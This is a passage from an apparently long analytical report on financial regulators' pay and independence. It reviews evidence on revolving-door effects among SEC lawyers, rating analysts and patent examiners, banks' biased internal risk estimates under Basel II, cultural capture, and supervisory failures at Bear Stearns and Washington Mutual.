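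As a group, the lawyers who left for law firms were not softer than the others. Their damages were higher, but only among cases in which the SEC collected any, and they did no more than their colleagues to bring criminal proceedings or sue chief executives. The clearer difference was among lawyers who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. deHaan and colleagues counted how many times each law firm appeared for the defence in their sample. Moving from the middle of this scale to the 75th percentile, roughly one more appearance, went with these differences in the cases that the lawyer had handled at the SEC:

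| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Damages, in cases with any | 28% higher |
| Likelihood of criminal proceedings | 6.8% higher |
| Likelihood of a suit against the chief executive | 7.4% higher |

The result for chief executives falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, but all three results are in the same direction. They also fit the human capital hypothesis, because firms that defend SEC cases have the most use for a lawyer who has brought them. The results held up when deHaan and colleagues adjusted for the lawyers' education, experience and estimated likelihood of leaving.

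Some results did suggest leniency. Among lawyers who later joined firms with a large SEC practice, those based in Washington, near the agency's leaders, were less likely to be involved in criminal proceedings. The SEC also collected lower damages when the defending law firms employed more of its former lawyers, and lawyers in their last year at the SEC were less likely to sue a chief executive. But lawyers were more likely to be involved in criminal proceedings against companies near their own office, where future clients might be, and younger lawyers behaved like older ones.

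These exceptions deserve some weight but not much. Each appeared in only one of the three measures. deHaan and colleagues ran about fifteen such comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one significant result at the 5% threshold. The last-year effect disappeared when they compared the same lawyers' earlier and later cases, although only 15 lawyers had cases in both periods.

The cases that never reached court are a more serious gap. The SEC's trial lawyers usually take over after the agency has decided to sue, so most of the people in this study had little say in whether a company faced charges. deHaan and colleagues checked for favours indirectly by looking at scandals that attracted heavy press coverage. The SEC has little choice but to act in those cases, so a lawyer who wanted to do a favour would have to seek a mild penalty rather than drop the case. They found no sign of milder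 penalties. But the check assumes that a lawyer willing to drop a case with little press coverage would also risk seeking a mild penalty in a heavily covered one.

There is some direct evidence of favours at that earlier stage. *Revolving Regulators*, a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), says the SEC's inspector general identified cases in which the revolving door appeared to help hold off enforcement or other oversight. Among them were cases involving Bear Stearns, an investment bank that collapsed in 2008, and the financier Allen Stanford's Ponzi scheme. A few scandals cannot show how common such favours are, but they involve decisions that the lawsuit data leave out.

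The sample is also limited to accounting cases, which make up about a third of the SEC's civil cases, and it excludes rule-writers and senior officials. Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"*, discussed how the study measured job incentives and regulatory oversight. Counting a law firm's appearances in 284 cases is a rough guide to how much it values SEC experience. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, still judged the research on SEC staff departures inconclusive.

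*Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2024) studies the careers of senior regulators and suggests that the prospect of private-sector work encourages them to regulate and enforce actively, which displays their competence. This fits the findings on SEC lawyers, but it would also fit regulatory schooling, since an official who writes many rules creates demand for people who understand them.

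### What firms gain from hiring former regulators

If firms hire regulators to reward past favours or gain new ones, the benefits should appear at the firms. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) examined financial firms that hired executives who had worked at the Federal Reserve, the SEC, the FDIC, the OCC and two bodies that oversee brokers and derivatives markets. Between 2001 and 2015, the number of top executives with this experience rose by 24% per firm. Firms also paid them a salary premium.

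Share prices rose by an average of 0.6%, adjusted for movements in the industry, on the day a firm announced the appointment of a former regulator. The average rise was 0.8% when the appointee became a director or one of the top three executives. For a bank worth $10 billion, 0.6% is $60 million, far more than the new executive's salary. Other changes among the top three executives brought no such gain. Investors evidently thought former regulators were valuable, but the reaction does not show whether they expected expert advice or lenient treatment.

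Changes at the firms after these hires are better evidence. In the following quarter, firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average level. The firms also reduced their leverage, meaning that they relied less on borrowed money, partly by paying smaller dividends. Most of these changes were larger when the new executive came from a bank regulator than from an agency that polices markets, according to *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*. The changes did not occur when firms hired executives without regulatory experience, or regulators from agencies that did not oversee them.

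Shive and Forster favour the schooling hypothesis because a firm that had bought protection from its regulator would have less reason to become safer. They also found little sign of fewer enforcement actions or lower fines in the two years before and after the hire. But they could count only public actions, and concluded that any exchange of favours was "not flagrant".

The new executive may not have caused the fall in risk. Shive and Forster suggest that some firms had already come under pressure from a regulator and hired a former official to help them respond. If so, the share-price gain could partly reflect investors' relief that the firm was dealing with its problems. The study is also better evidence of what former regulators do for their new employers than of how they behaved in office, since an official who had been lenient for years could still know how to make a bank safer.

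Other research confirms that investors value these appointments. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, an article in the Journal of Financial and Quantitative Analysis, cites similar share-price gains in the United States and the European Union. The gains from hiring former EU commissioners were larger when they joined firms straight after leaving office. Fresher knowledge or fresher contacts could explain the difference.

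Many officials move to large companies, but their paths vary. Asaf Eckstein and two co-authors studied 6,430 directors and executives at S&P 500 companies and summarised the results in *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). They found that 495 (7.7%) had worked in government, including 65 at the Federal Reserve and 13 at the SEC. Only 128 of the 495 had moved within the same sector, so most were not obvious candidates for a reward from a company they had overseen. They argue that the revolving door's effects depend on the agency, the official's seniority and the new job. Their data show that movement varies in these ways, but they did not measure how officials behaved in office.

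### Credit-rating analysts

Credit-rating agencies are private companies that usually charge the borrowers they rate. Much like regulators, their analysts can be tempted to go easy on firms that might hire them. Researchers can check the analysts' judgments because ratings are public.

*Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied credit rating analysts who left to work for firms they had rated. It tracked how the gap between their ratings and other agencies' ratings of the same firms changed before they moved. If a firm's finances had improved, the other agencies should have become more favourable too. The analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before switching jobs, but not those of the other firms they rated. Market measures of credit quality also indicated that the inflated ratings had become less informative.

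The effect was modest, roughly 10% of a standard deviation in the ratings, as reported in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018), a study of patent examiners. According to deHaan and colleagues, Cornaggia and her co-authors found in a 2013 draft that these analysts were generally tough raters except in their last year.

Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, reached a more favourable view of the revolving door. She linked the careers of 245 analysts at Moody's, one of the largest rating agencies, to 24,406 ratings it issued between 2000 and 2009 for securities backed by pools of loans. Of these analysts, 27% later joined a prestigious investment bank that sold securities rated by Moody's, and 13% joined one whose deals they had rated themselves. Kempf measured an analyst's accuracy by how far Moody's later corrected the initial rating. A separate team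 made the corrections, so analysts could not hide their mistakes.

Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than colleagues rating similar products at the same time were 78% more likely to join one of these banks. To test whether the hope of a job had improved their work, Kempf looked for changes in their job prospects that had little to do with their ability. She used sudden changes in demand for investment bankers. She also used departures by colleagues who had started at Moody's in the same year but rated other kinds of securities, reasoning that contacts at a bank would help an analyst's application. Both methods indicated that a one-standard-deviation increase in the likelihood of being hired made the same analyst's ratings 38% to 44% more accurate.

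Kempf nonetheless found, as Cornaggia and her co-authors had, that analysts favoured their future employers. Optimistic ratings did not improve an analyst's chances of being hired by banks in general, but optimism about one bank's deals made that bank more likely to hire the analyst. In a 2017 draft, Kempf concluded that banks rewarded analysts "mainly for accuracy rather than favors". The two studies differ because Kempf also looked at the rest of the analysts' work and found that the hope of a job improved it.

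She compared analysts with colleagues at the same agency, in years when Moody's and its competitors gave high ratings to many securities that later collapsed. If all the analysts were too generous, even the most accurate could have been much too generous. The study supports the claim that job prospects made some analysts better than others, but it doesn't show that the agency's ratings were sound.

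### Patent examiners

Tabakovic and Wollmann's study has the cleanest design in this literature, though it covers patent examiners rather than financial regulators. Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Many later take better-paid jobs at the law firms that file applications. About 1,000 of more than 10,000 examiners did so during the study period, according to Chicago Booth Review.

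Tabakovic and Wollmann analysed just over a million applications from 2001 to 2015. The office allocates applications roughly at random within each specialised unit, so examiners cannot choose easy ones from firms they favour. Each examiner also handles applications from many law firms, so Tabakovic and Wollmann could compare decisions by the same person. This controls for differences in general ability or strictness between examiners who leave and those who stay.

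Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. In the most demanding comparison, the difference was about 8.5 percentage points. Examiners also favored other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, where they might also have looked for work, by 5 percentage points. The extra patents also seem to have been weaker. Patents granted to future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a common though imperfect measure of quality.

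Tabakovic and Wollmann's findings make it unlikely that patent examiners favour a law firm, and want to work there, simply because its applications are good. They looked at where examiners had gone to university, which was settled before the examiners judged any applications. Examiners who later left tended to take jobs near their old universities, and while at the patent office they had granted more patents to firms in those areas. Examiners who stayed showed no such preference.

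Yet patents granted by examiners who later left received about 6% to 9% more citations overall than patents granted by their colleagues. Like Kempf's analysts, these examiners seem to have done better work in general but worse work when a likely employer was involved.

### When officials show off and when they do favours

The studies of individuals fit together better once future employers are separated from everyone else.

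| Officials or analysts | Whom they were judging | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SEC trial lawyers | Clients of law firms they did not later join | Tougher, if bound for firms with an SEC practice |
| Moody's analysts | Issuers of all kinds | More accurate |
| Corporate-rating analysts | Their future employer | Too generous |
| Patent examiners | Clients of their future employer | Too generous |

In the first row, deHaan and colleagues found no SEC lawyer who joined a law firm that the lawyer had opposed in court. Only four joined a firm that had ever defended a case alongside one of those opposing firms. The study is good evidence about lawyers' conduct in general, but it hardly tests whether they would favour a firm that was about to hire them. A law firm also has little reason to resent a lawyer for being tough on another firm's clients, and it may be able to charge more for that lawyer's advice.

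Being tough helps a regulator's career when outsiders can see who did the work. Court dockets list the SEC's lawyers by name, so law firms that defend such cases can judge how hard each one fought. For a favour to help, the official has to know which firm might offer a job and have enough freedom to help it, and that firm has to notice. Patent examiners meet these conditions. The cover page of each decision names both the examiner and the law firm, and Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the supervisor's approval of junior examiners' work as mostly a "rubber stamp".

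Timing matters for the same reason. An official several years from leaving may not know where the next job will be, so it is safer to build a good general reputation. Once talks with one employer begin, the official knows whom to favour. The 2013 draft on rating analysts found leniency in the final year, and deHaan and colleagues found weak signs of it among SEC lawyers. Lucca and colleagues cite an older study of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephones, where commissioners who later joined the industry voted for it more often in their last year.

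This account suggests more caution about bank supervision than the enforcement data alone would. The orders that Lucca and colleagues counted are public and mostly concern banks already in trouble. For healthier banks, examiners typically rely on undisclosed measures, such as private commitments from managers. The bank can see whether an examiner was helpful in that work, but other employers cannot see whether the examiner was shrewd. This makes it easier for examiners to seek jobs by doing favours than by showing their ability. Alternating examinations between state and federal staff offers some protection, because the next examiners may lower an unusually generous rating. None of these studies directly tested for favours by matching individual examiners' ratings with the banks that later hired them.

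### How the pay gap affects each motive

A larger pay gap gives officials more reason to do whatever improves their chances of getting an industry job. Suppose a bank pays $100,000 a year more than the regulator, and some action would raise an examiner's chance of a job there by 5 percentage points. That action is worth $5,000 in expected pay for each year in the new job. If the gap doubles, it is worth $10,000. The calculation is the same whether the action is spending weekends on a difficult case or overlooking a bad loan. Which of these would help the examiner get the job depends on what the bank wants in the people it hires.

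Under regulatory schooling, a graduate accepts low pay at a regulator to gain experience that will raise later pay. A wider pay gap means giving up more income for each year there, so the job is worthwhile only if the later raise makes up for it. If a bank would pay the graduate just as much without that experience, a wider gap is a reason to go straight to the bank. Shive and Forster found a salary premium for former regulators, which suggests that some employers do pay for the experience, at least at senior levels.

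None of these researchers isolated the effect of a change in the pay gap. The closest evidence comes from changes in how easily people could get outside jobs. Patent examiners' extra leniency towards their future employers averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong private-sector job growth, compared with 7.4 in years of weak growth. Moody's analysts became more accurate when their chances of joining a bank improved. Better outside prospects seem to have strengthened both favouritism and effort, which is what we would expect from a wider pay gap, based on the calculation above.

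Favouritism can occur with a narrower pay gap than the one usually quoted for finance. According to Tabakovic and Wollmann (2024), patent examiners earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000 after two years, including incentive pay. Those who left without a law degree could expect $100,000 or more, and new patent attorneys could earn as much as $160,000. The initial raise may have been small for some examiners, but granting a doubtful patent required little of them and carried little risk. A bank examiner who ignored a serious problem would risk far more if the bank failed, so that favour would presumably require a larger reward.

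The SEC study comes closest to testing the effect of pay itself. Its cases run from 1990 to 2007, and Congress let the agency raise salaries in 2002. But deHaan and colleagues combined all the years in their main estimates, so these do not show whether lawyers behaved differently once the SEC could pay them more.

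## How do regulators come to depend on the industry's own expertise?

An examiner who does not want to work for a bank may still depend on it to tell her how risky its loans are. Regulators have relied on the industry's expertise in four main ways: they have let banks estimate the risks that determine their own capital requirements, written private credit ratings into the rules, hired people from the firms they supervise, and accepted information that those firms select and explain. Low pay is one possible reason, since an agency that cannot afford its own experts has to rely on other people's. But even a regulator that paid Wall Street salaries would need the banks' data and have to learn about new products from the people who invented them.

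### Banks' own estimates of risk

A bank's capital is funding from shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose money. Regulators require more capital for riskier assets, so someone has to measure the risk. Under Basel I, an international agreement of 1988, regulators sorted assets into a few broad groups, each with a fixed risk weight between 0 and 100%. A bank multiplied each asset by its weight and added up the results. Its capital had to be at least 8% of this total, a minimum that the next agreement, Basel II, kept. An ordinary company loan had a weight of 100%, so a €10 million loan required €800,000 of capital whether the borrower was sound or struggling. Banks could therefore lend to riskier companies, at higher interest, without holding more capital.

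Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks either keep the fixed weights for company loans or ask their supervisor for permission to use an internal ratings-based approach. A bank's own risk measures are primary inputs to the capital calculation under this approach, according to the Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005). In the simpler version, the bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and regulators supply the formula and standard values for everything else. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates how much the borrower would owe at default and how much of that the bank would lose.

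A small change in a borrower's estimated probability of default can save a bank a good deal of capital. Behn, Haselmann and Vig calculated in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2021) that raising a typical German borrower's estimated default probability by 22%, from 0.38%, would increase required capital by 12.5%. The table applies their result to an unsecured €10 million loan, assuming a risk weight of 60% at the lower estimate.

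| Method | Estimated default probability | Risk weight | Required capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | Not used | 100% | €800,000 |
| Internal model, higher estimate | 0.46% | 67.5% | €540,000 |
| Internal model, lower estimate | 0.38% | 60% | €480,000 |

Choosing the lower estimate saves the bank €60,000 of capital, or 11%. A supervisor would find it hard to show that the bank was wrong, because the higher estimate implies 4.6 defaults a year among 1,000 such borrowers and the lower one 3.8, and chance alone could easily move the count by two.

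German supervisors examined a bank's model before the bank could use it to set capital, and the bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and supervisors lacked the resources to examine them all at once, so banks switched to the model-based approach one group of loans at a time.

This delay let Behn and colleagues test whether the estimates were biased. Of the 1,603 German banks in their data, 45 applied to use internal models, and for several years these banks had some loans under each system. The banks estimated default probabilities for both groups of loans, but the estimates affected capital only for loans under the new approach. Some companies had borrowed from two of these banks, with one loan under each system. The probability describes the company rather than the loan, so the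 two banks' estimates should have been similar. Estimates for the same company in the same year were 22% to 29% lower when they determined capital, and the implied capital requirements were 12.5% to 17.5% lower.

The estimates were also lower than the default rates that followed. Behn and colleagues calculated that if supervisors had used actual default rates, required capital for these loans would have been €34.7 billion, or 76%, higher. The shortfall appeared every year up to 2012, in both a downturn and a recovery, so a single bad year does not explain it. It was larger at banks that were short of capital. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans they assessed with their own models, which suggests they knew these loans were risky.

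The bias can arise without fraud. Default estimates did not fall significantly when banks moved existing loans to the new system, and the bias was worse for loans made after the reform. Behn and colleagues compare the result to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. For example, a loan officer who hears that a company's managers are quarrelling has less reason to enter this in the model if doing so would raise the bank's capital requirement.

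Better-paid supervisors might have caught some of this, although the study has no information on their pay. The estimates were in the German central bank's credit register. Anyone with access could have compared two banks' figures for the same company without understanding either model, so this check required mandatory reporting and some staff time more than rare talent. Judging a new model before many of its borrowers had defaulted was much harder, and higher salaries would not have provided the missing data on defaults. The later Basel III rules still allow internal models but limit how far banks can use them to reduce their capital requirements.

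### Credit ratings in the rules

The Basel II text published by the BIS also let banks that kept the fixed weights use ratings from private agencies that national supervisors had approved. These ratings determined how much capital a bank needed to protect the public against its failure. A rating of AA− or better reduced a company's risk weight from 100% to 20%, which cut the capital required for a €10 million loan from €800,000 to €160,000.

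A borrower usually pays the agency that rates its debt. Under this arrangement, called issuer-pays, a strict agency may lose customers to a more generous one. Investors who buy the debt would normally object to inflated ratings, because they lose money if the borrower defaults. But capital rules let a bank hold less capital against highly rated debt, so a bank that buys the debt has some reason to welcome a generous rating. Agencies still have reputations to protect, since investors will ignore ratings that often prove wrong. The capital rules weaken this incentive, because a high rating continues to reduce the capital a bank needs even after investors have begun to doubt it.

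Outside ratings can still help supervisors check a bank's own figures. In Behn and colleagues' data, banks underestimated default risk less for companies that had an outside rating, perhaps because supervisors could compare the bank's estimate with the rating. The evidence is thin, since only 0.1% of the companies had such a rating and the paper does not print the results.

Higher pay would do little to reduce regulators' dependence on credit ratings. If a rule gives a bond a low risk weight because of its rating, even a very able examiner who thinks the rating is absurd cannot change the weight. To do without the rating agencies, a regulator would have to either use cruder rules or rate thousands of borrowers and securities itself, which would require a large staff whatever it paid them. In 2010 Congress told American regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules.

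### Recruits and staff on loan

A regulator can gain expertise by hiring from the industry, which is easiest when banks are cutting jobs. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed), which supervises many of the largest American banks, hired almost all the staff it needed to expand its supervision group by 18%. According to the Federal Reserve's *FRB New York Operations Review Internal Team Scope Memorandum* (2009), many of them had valuable industry experience, but it could take time for them to develop a supervisory perspective. Bankers who are used to asking whether a deal will make money have to learn to ask who will bear the loss if it goes wrong.

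Agencies have strong reasons to recruit from banks. Someone who has run a trading desk knows which risks traders leave out of their reports. An agency might need years to teach this to a graduate, who may well leave before learning it. Recruits from banks can also train their new colleagues, making the agency less dependent on outsiders later.

One objection to hiring regulators from the industry is that they bring its assumptions with them. *Financial regulators and the private sector*, a study by Vassalos with the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, traced the careers of officials in the European Commission department that drafts financial law. Between 2008 and 2017, 6 of its 27 heads of unit and 7 of its 22 deputy heads had previously worked for the financial industry. Vassalos argues that such officials tend to prefer solutions that suit the private sector. He cites a study of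 central bankers in OECD countries, which found that those from the financial industry deregulated more than the others. But governments that wanted deregulation may have chosen people from the industry to carry it out.

These counts use a broad definition of the industry. Among the seven deputies, Vassalos includes people from a law firm, an accounting firm, a lobbying consultancy and a think tank, and lists only two with jobs in banking itself. One head of unit had left a bank in 1986, almost thirty years before taking charge of the unit, and had spent far longer at the Commission than at the bank.

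Regulators can also borrow staff from firms. A secondee works at the agency for a fixed period while still employed by the firm, then goes back. This gives the agency current knowledge at little cost, but it creates a sharper conflict of interest than permanent recruitment. Secondees know which firm will decide their next promotion, and the studies of patent examiners and rating analysts found favouritism where people were judging a future employer. An agency can limit the danger by keeping secondees away from their own firm's affairs, but then it can't use what they know best.

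### Information that the firm selects and explains

Regulators depend most directly on firms when a product is new. In 1979 David Beim, then head of investment banking at Bankers Trust, began building a business in swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange streams of payments. About a year later the New York Fed asked if it could send a team to learn about them. Beim recalled in a statement to a US Senate subcommittee (*Testimony of David O. Beim*, 2014) that he spent several hours explaining swaps to the officials. They left with only an elementary understanding compared with that of bankers who worked on swaps full time.

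A person who explains a product chooses which examples and risks to mention, and a newcomer cannot easily tell what is missing, though Beim does not suggest that he misled the officials. The officials could have demanded every swap contract the bank had signed, but they would still have needed someone to explain what the bank was trying to achieve with them. Beim calls this the difference between information and insight.

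A firm can also make itself necessary by sending regulators too much information. Regulators must consider everything that outsiders submit on a proposed rule, and the legal scholar Wendy Wagner has argued that interest groups exploit this by flooding agencies with complex material. Meeting mostly with industry adds to the problem. In early 2011 the head of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American derivatives regulator, said that more than 90% of his agency's 475 meetings over the previous five months had probably been with large institutions or corporations. Campaigners estimated that 92% of meetings held by the Commission department that Vassalos studied were with corporate interests. These figures don't measure how much the meetings influenced officials.

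Beim argues that supervisors need a cooperative relationship with banks because a bank that feels attacked will hand over only the facts. *Banking tail often wags the Fed's regulatory dog*, an article in The Conversation, similarly argues that supervisors and banks have to work closely to share expertise, and that this makes some cultural capture almost unavoidable.

### Cultural capture

Cultural capture means that regulators come to favour an industry through shared outlook, status and daily contact, without any material reward. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), by the law professor James Kwak, gives the fullest account and describes three ways it could happen to officials who sincerely want to serve the public.

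People tend to trust those they see as members of their own group, even if the group was formed by chance. In one experiment that Kwak cites, Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although they had been assigned to platoons at random. Financial regulators often share an education and a profession with bankers, and many have former colleagues who now work in banking. Kwak tells of a bank executive who in 2010 introduced himself to someone he took for a visitor from the new consumer protection agency. "No, I'm one of you," replied the person, who worked for the bank's usual regulator.

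Status also affects whom people listen to. In another experiment, researchers gave players a trivia quiz and labelled some of them "stars", in effect at random. Other players offered the stars more money. Before the crisis, finance drew status from its wealth, its glamour and the support of famous economists. When banks proposed to calculate capital with statistical models of likely losses, regulators who could not follow the mathematics had to choose between old rules that everyone knew were crude and a new theory with Nobel laureates behind it. The SEC accepted such models from the largest investment banks.

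Finally, people care about the opinion of those they meet regularly. Kwak cites a study of supermarket cashiers whose speed depended on how fast the colleagues behind them were working. The effect disappeared among cashiers who rarely shared shifts. An examiner who sees the same bankers every week may hesitate to embarrass them, even if she would never want to work for them. She seldom meets the bank customers who would benefit if she were stricter.

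These experiments show that the three influences are real, but not that they changed any decision about a bank. Kwak accepts that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture was decisive, because an official who adopts the industry's view may simply have found its arguments convincing. Before the crisis, many economists with no connection to regulators believed that freer financial markets would benefit the public. Kwak again concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) that the effect is hard to identify in data. In *Turning a Blind Eye* (2013), Wilmarth treats a similar idea, "cognitive capture", as only one of four sources of Wall Street's influence, alongside lobbying and campaign money, competition between regulators to attract large firms, and officials' fear of political retaliation.

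Of Kwak's three influences, status is most clearly connected to the pay gap. In his example, an official looks up to a bank's lawyer partly because the lawyer earns several times as much. A raise would narrow that gap, though not the one between an examiner and a bank's chief executive. It could also strengthen regulators' sense of belonging to the same group as bankers, if a better-paying agency hired more people from the schools and firms that banks hire from.

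### The review of the New York Fed

The best-known account of deference inside a regulator also comes from Beim, by then a professor at Columbia Business School. In 2009 William Dudley, president of the New York Fed, asked him to study, with eight of its senior vice presidents, what it should learn from the financial crisis. Their report was confidential, but a commission investigating the crisis obtained it and published it online.

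Beim and his colleagues found that New York Fed supervisors "paid excessive deference to banks", searched for problems less aggressively as a result, and failed to follow up forcefully on those they found. Beim later told the Senate that he had seen timidity, but no evidence of the New York Fed putting banks' interests ahead of the public's. He calls this timidity a weak form of capture, in which the rules remain in place but supervisors do not press banks to follow them.

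The review also found that officers were "intensely deferential to their superiors, similar to an army", kept knowledge within their own departments, and feared speaking up. This complicates the usual reading of the report, because an examiner who kept quiet about a bank may have feared her boss more than the bank. Higher pay would not make it safer for her to disagree, and it would give her more to lose if she were dismissed.

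Beim himself puts more weight on the pay gap. He believes that all bright mid-career regulators have some hope of a better-paid job at a regulated firm, and that this hope makes them deferential. His example is an official who was timid towards Goldman Sachs and later joined another financial company. Beim thinks the prospect of such a job must have been in the back of the man's mind, but this is a guess about motive. The studies of SEC lawyers and Moody's analysts show that similar hopes can also make people tougher or more accurate. Beim says that every bank regulator has the same problem, although he reviewed only one.

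A later episode, if reported accurately, suggests that employing experts is not enough when a regulator doesn't let them use their knowledge. In 2014 the news organisation ProPublica reported that a senior New York Fed official had blocked the Fed's own risk specialists from investigating the "London Whale" trading losses at JPMorgan.

### What better pay could change

Imagining a regulator that could hire anyone at the market rate helps separate the causes of this dependence. Such a regulator could employ people who had built risk models, keep them long enough to train others, and stop asking bankers for basic explanations. This would solve much of the problem that worries Schwarcz, which is that staff cannot interpret the documents they already have.

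Higher pay would help a regulator less when a product is very new. When Beim gave his lesson on swaps around 1980, hardly anyone outside a few banks understood them, so even an agency that paid well would have struggled to hire an expert. As swaps spread, there were more people an agency could have hired to explain them. An agency that still relied on bankers to explain swaps ten years later would have had a staffing problem, and low pay could have been part of the reason.

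Hiring experts would not be enough for a regulator to learn what a particular bank holds today, what its borrowers have said in private, or why its managers approved a trade. To find out, the regulator needs legal powers to demand data, standard formats for receiving it, and regular access to the people involved. Unlike any of the banks, it can also see many of them at once. The German register made it possible to detect biased estimates by comparing banks.

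However well supervisors were paid, they would still need bankers to talk to them, but pay could affect how willing supervisors are to annoy them. Examiners who depend on a bank for every explanation have good reason to stay on friendly terms with it, and they have less reason to if they can work out most of the answer themselves.

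## Did low pay cause the supervisory failures before 2008?

Philippon and Reshef made the charge most strongly in their 2009 draft, where they wrote that regulators "did not have the human capital to keep up" with the financial industry. Their index of how complex and non-routine occupations are makes this plausible. As pay in finance rose relative to pay elsewhere after 1980, jobs in finance also became more complex and less routine relative to other jobs, so supervisors had harder work to check.

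Low pay can explain a particular failure only if the agency's staff did not understand the danger and higher salaries would have attracted people who did. The agency must also have had the legal power to act on their advice, and leaders willing to use it. If examiners described a danger correctly and their superiors did nothing, hiring better examiners would not have prevented the failure.

Low pay could also have harmed supervision by leaving jobs unfilled, leading examiners to quit sooner, or making them reluctant to offend a future employer. These weaker claims need different evidence, such as vacancies, high turnover, or findings that examiners softened or abandoned. Official inquiries into five failures contain some of this evidence.

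### Bear Stearns

Bear Stearns was one of five large American investment banks whose parent companies no agency had explicit legal authority to supervise. In 2004 the SEC created the Consolidated Supervised Entities programme, which these firms could join or leave at will. A firm that joined let the SEC oversee the whole group, and in return gained the advantage of using mathematical models to calculate its brokerage arm's capital. The firms also had reason to join because European rules restricted American groups without a group-wide supervisor.

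In March 2008 lenders stopped financing Bear Stearns, and JPMorgan bought it with support from the New York Fed. The fullest account of the supervision is *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), an audit by the SEC's Office of Inspector General. SEC staff had noticed most of the bank's weaknesses. Even before Bear Stearns joined the SEC's supervision programme, they knew that its mortgage holdings had grown for several years and exceeded its internal limits. They also knew that it borrowed heavily, and that its risk managers sometimes lacked expertise in mortgage securities, worked close to the traders they were meant to check, and failed to keep their models up to date. Yet the staff did not make the bank reduce its mortgage holdings or its borrowing.

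SEC staff apparently failed to consider what would happen if the mortgage market froze while the mortgages themselves went bad. The auditors found no record that staff had discussed this with Bear Stearns. But Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, replied that risk models throughout American banking had left out a mortgage collapse on that scale. Highly paid people had built those models. Bear Stearns also paid Wall Street salaries, but its risk department was persistently short of staff and lost key people during the crisis.

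The SEC's team was small but not obviously weak. About 13 people with backgrounds in economics, accounting and finance monitored the firms in teams of three, and another seven carried out inspections. Several of the programme's staff had been there since it began, which does not suggest that many were leaving for Wall Street. But the inspectors had no head of office, and they completed no inspections in the 18 months after Cox transferred that work to their division. Doubling salaries without increasing the payroll would have halved the staff, leaving about ten people to oversee five investment banks.

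Other delays had little to do with expertise. Bear Stearns filed its annual report in February 2007, and the SEC took seven and a half months to send it questions about subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers). After several extensions, the bank replied on 31 January 2008, three and a half months late. The SEC's second reviewer finished reading the reply on 2 April, after the bank had collapsed.

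The division that ran the programme called the audit "fundamentally flawed". It complained that the auditors had not interviewed its senior managers and that their outside expert had spent only three hours with its staff. It also argued that Bear Stearns had exceeded the international capital standard and that the SEC had added a liquidity requirement of its own. The division compared this to building a ten-foot levee where the standard called for eight feet, and then facing a fifteen-foot storm surge. The SEC Office of Inspector General had not tried to establish what caused Bear Stearns to collapse, so the audit cannot show whether tougher supervision would have prevented it. But if the division is right, the fault lay in a standard that supervisors around the world used, whatever they were paid.

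They also disagreed about the SEC's powers. Cox blamed the programme's voluntary basis and closed it the day after the audit, saying that "voluntary regulation does not work", according to American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report*. The division maintained that it had always had the authority to make the firms raise capital or shrink. Whether the staff lacked the power to act on what they knew or had it and did not use it, the problem would not have been a failure to understand the bank.

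### Washington Mutual

Washington Mutual, America's largest thrift, failed in September 2008 after years of risky home lending with weak controls. *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010), a joint review by the Treasury and FDIC inspectors general, found that examiners from the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) had repeatedly criticised the bank's checks on borrowers, management and risk controls, and had produced hundreds of findings. The OTS devoted significant resources to these examinations, so a shortage of examiners does not explain the failure.

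The OTS still rated the bank satisfactory until 2008 and never took formal enforcement action. It relied largely on the bank's own tracking system to see whether the bank had fixed the problems. In March 2008 it required the board of directors to pass a resolution addressing weaknesses in earnings, loan quality, liquidity and compliance, but the resolution the board passed covered only short-term liquidity. The OTS waited until September to issue a memorandum with deadlines for correcting everything its examiners had found, and by then it was too late to save the bank.

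The FDIC, which insured the bank's deposits, had formed a more negative view of the bank than the OTS had. Both agencies were subject to the same pay-comparability law, so a difference in pay is unlikely to explain their disagreement. But the FDIC depended on the OTS for access. Under an agreement between the agencies, the FDIC had to show that a bank was very risky before its examiners could review information on site, yet it needed that information to show how risky the bank was. The OTS resisted giving the FDIC more access and, when it did, limited the FDIC's review of home loans. The FDIC also challenged the bank's rating in 2008, but the OTS did not agree to change it until seven days before the bank failed.

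The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, blamed a culture of deference at the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) to Washington Mutual's managers. It described demoralised examiners whose superiors did not support them, and an agency that excused risky lending as long as it was profitable in the short term. For a hearing on the bank, the subcommittee prepared a chart of documents on the OTS's internal views about its "inability to stop poor quality lending practices", so people inside the agency evidently knew what was wrong. Senator Carl Levin said that the OTS saw the bank as a "constituent", according to American Banker's *Wamu Policing Slammed; Levin Blames OTS Execs*.

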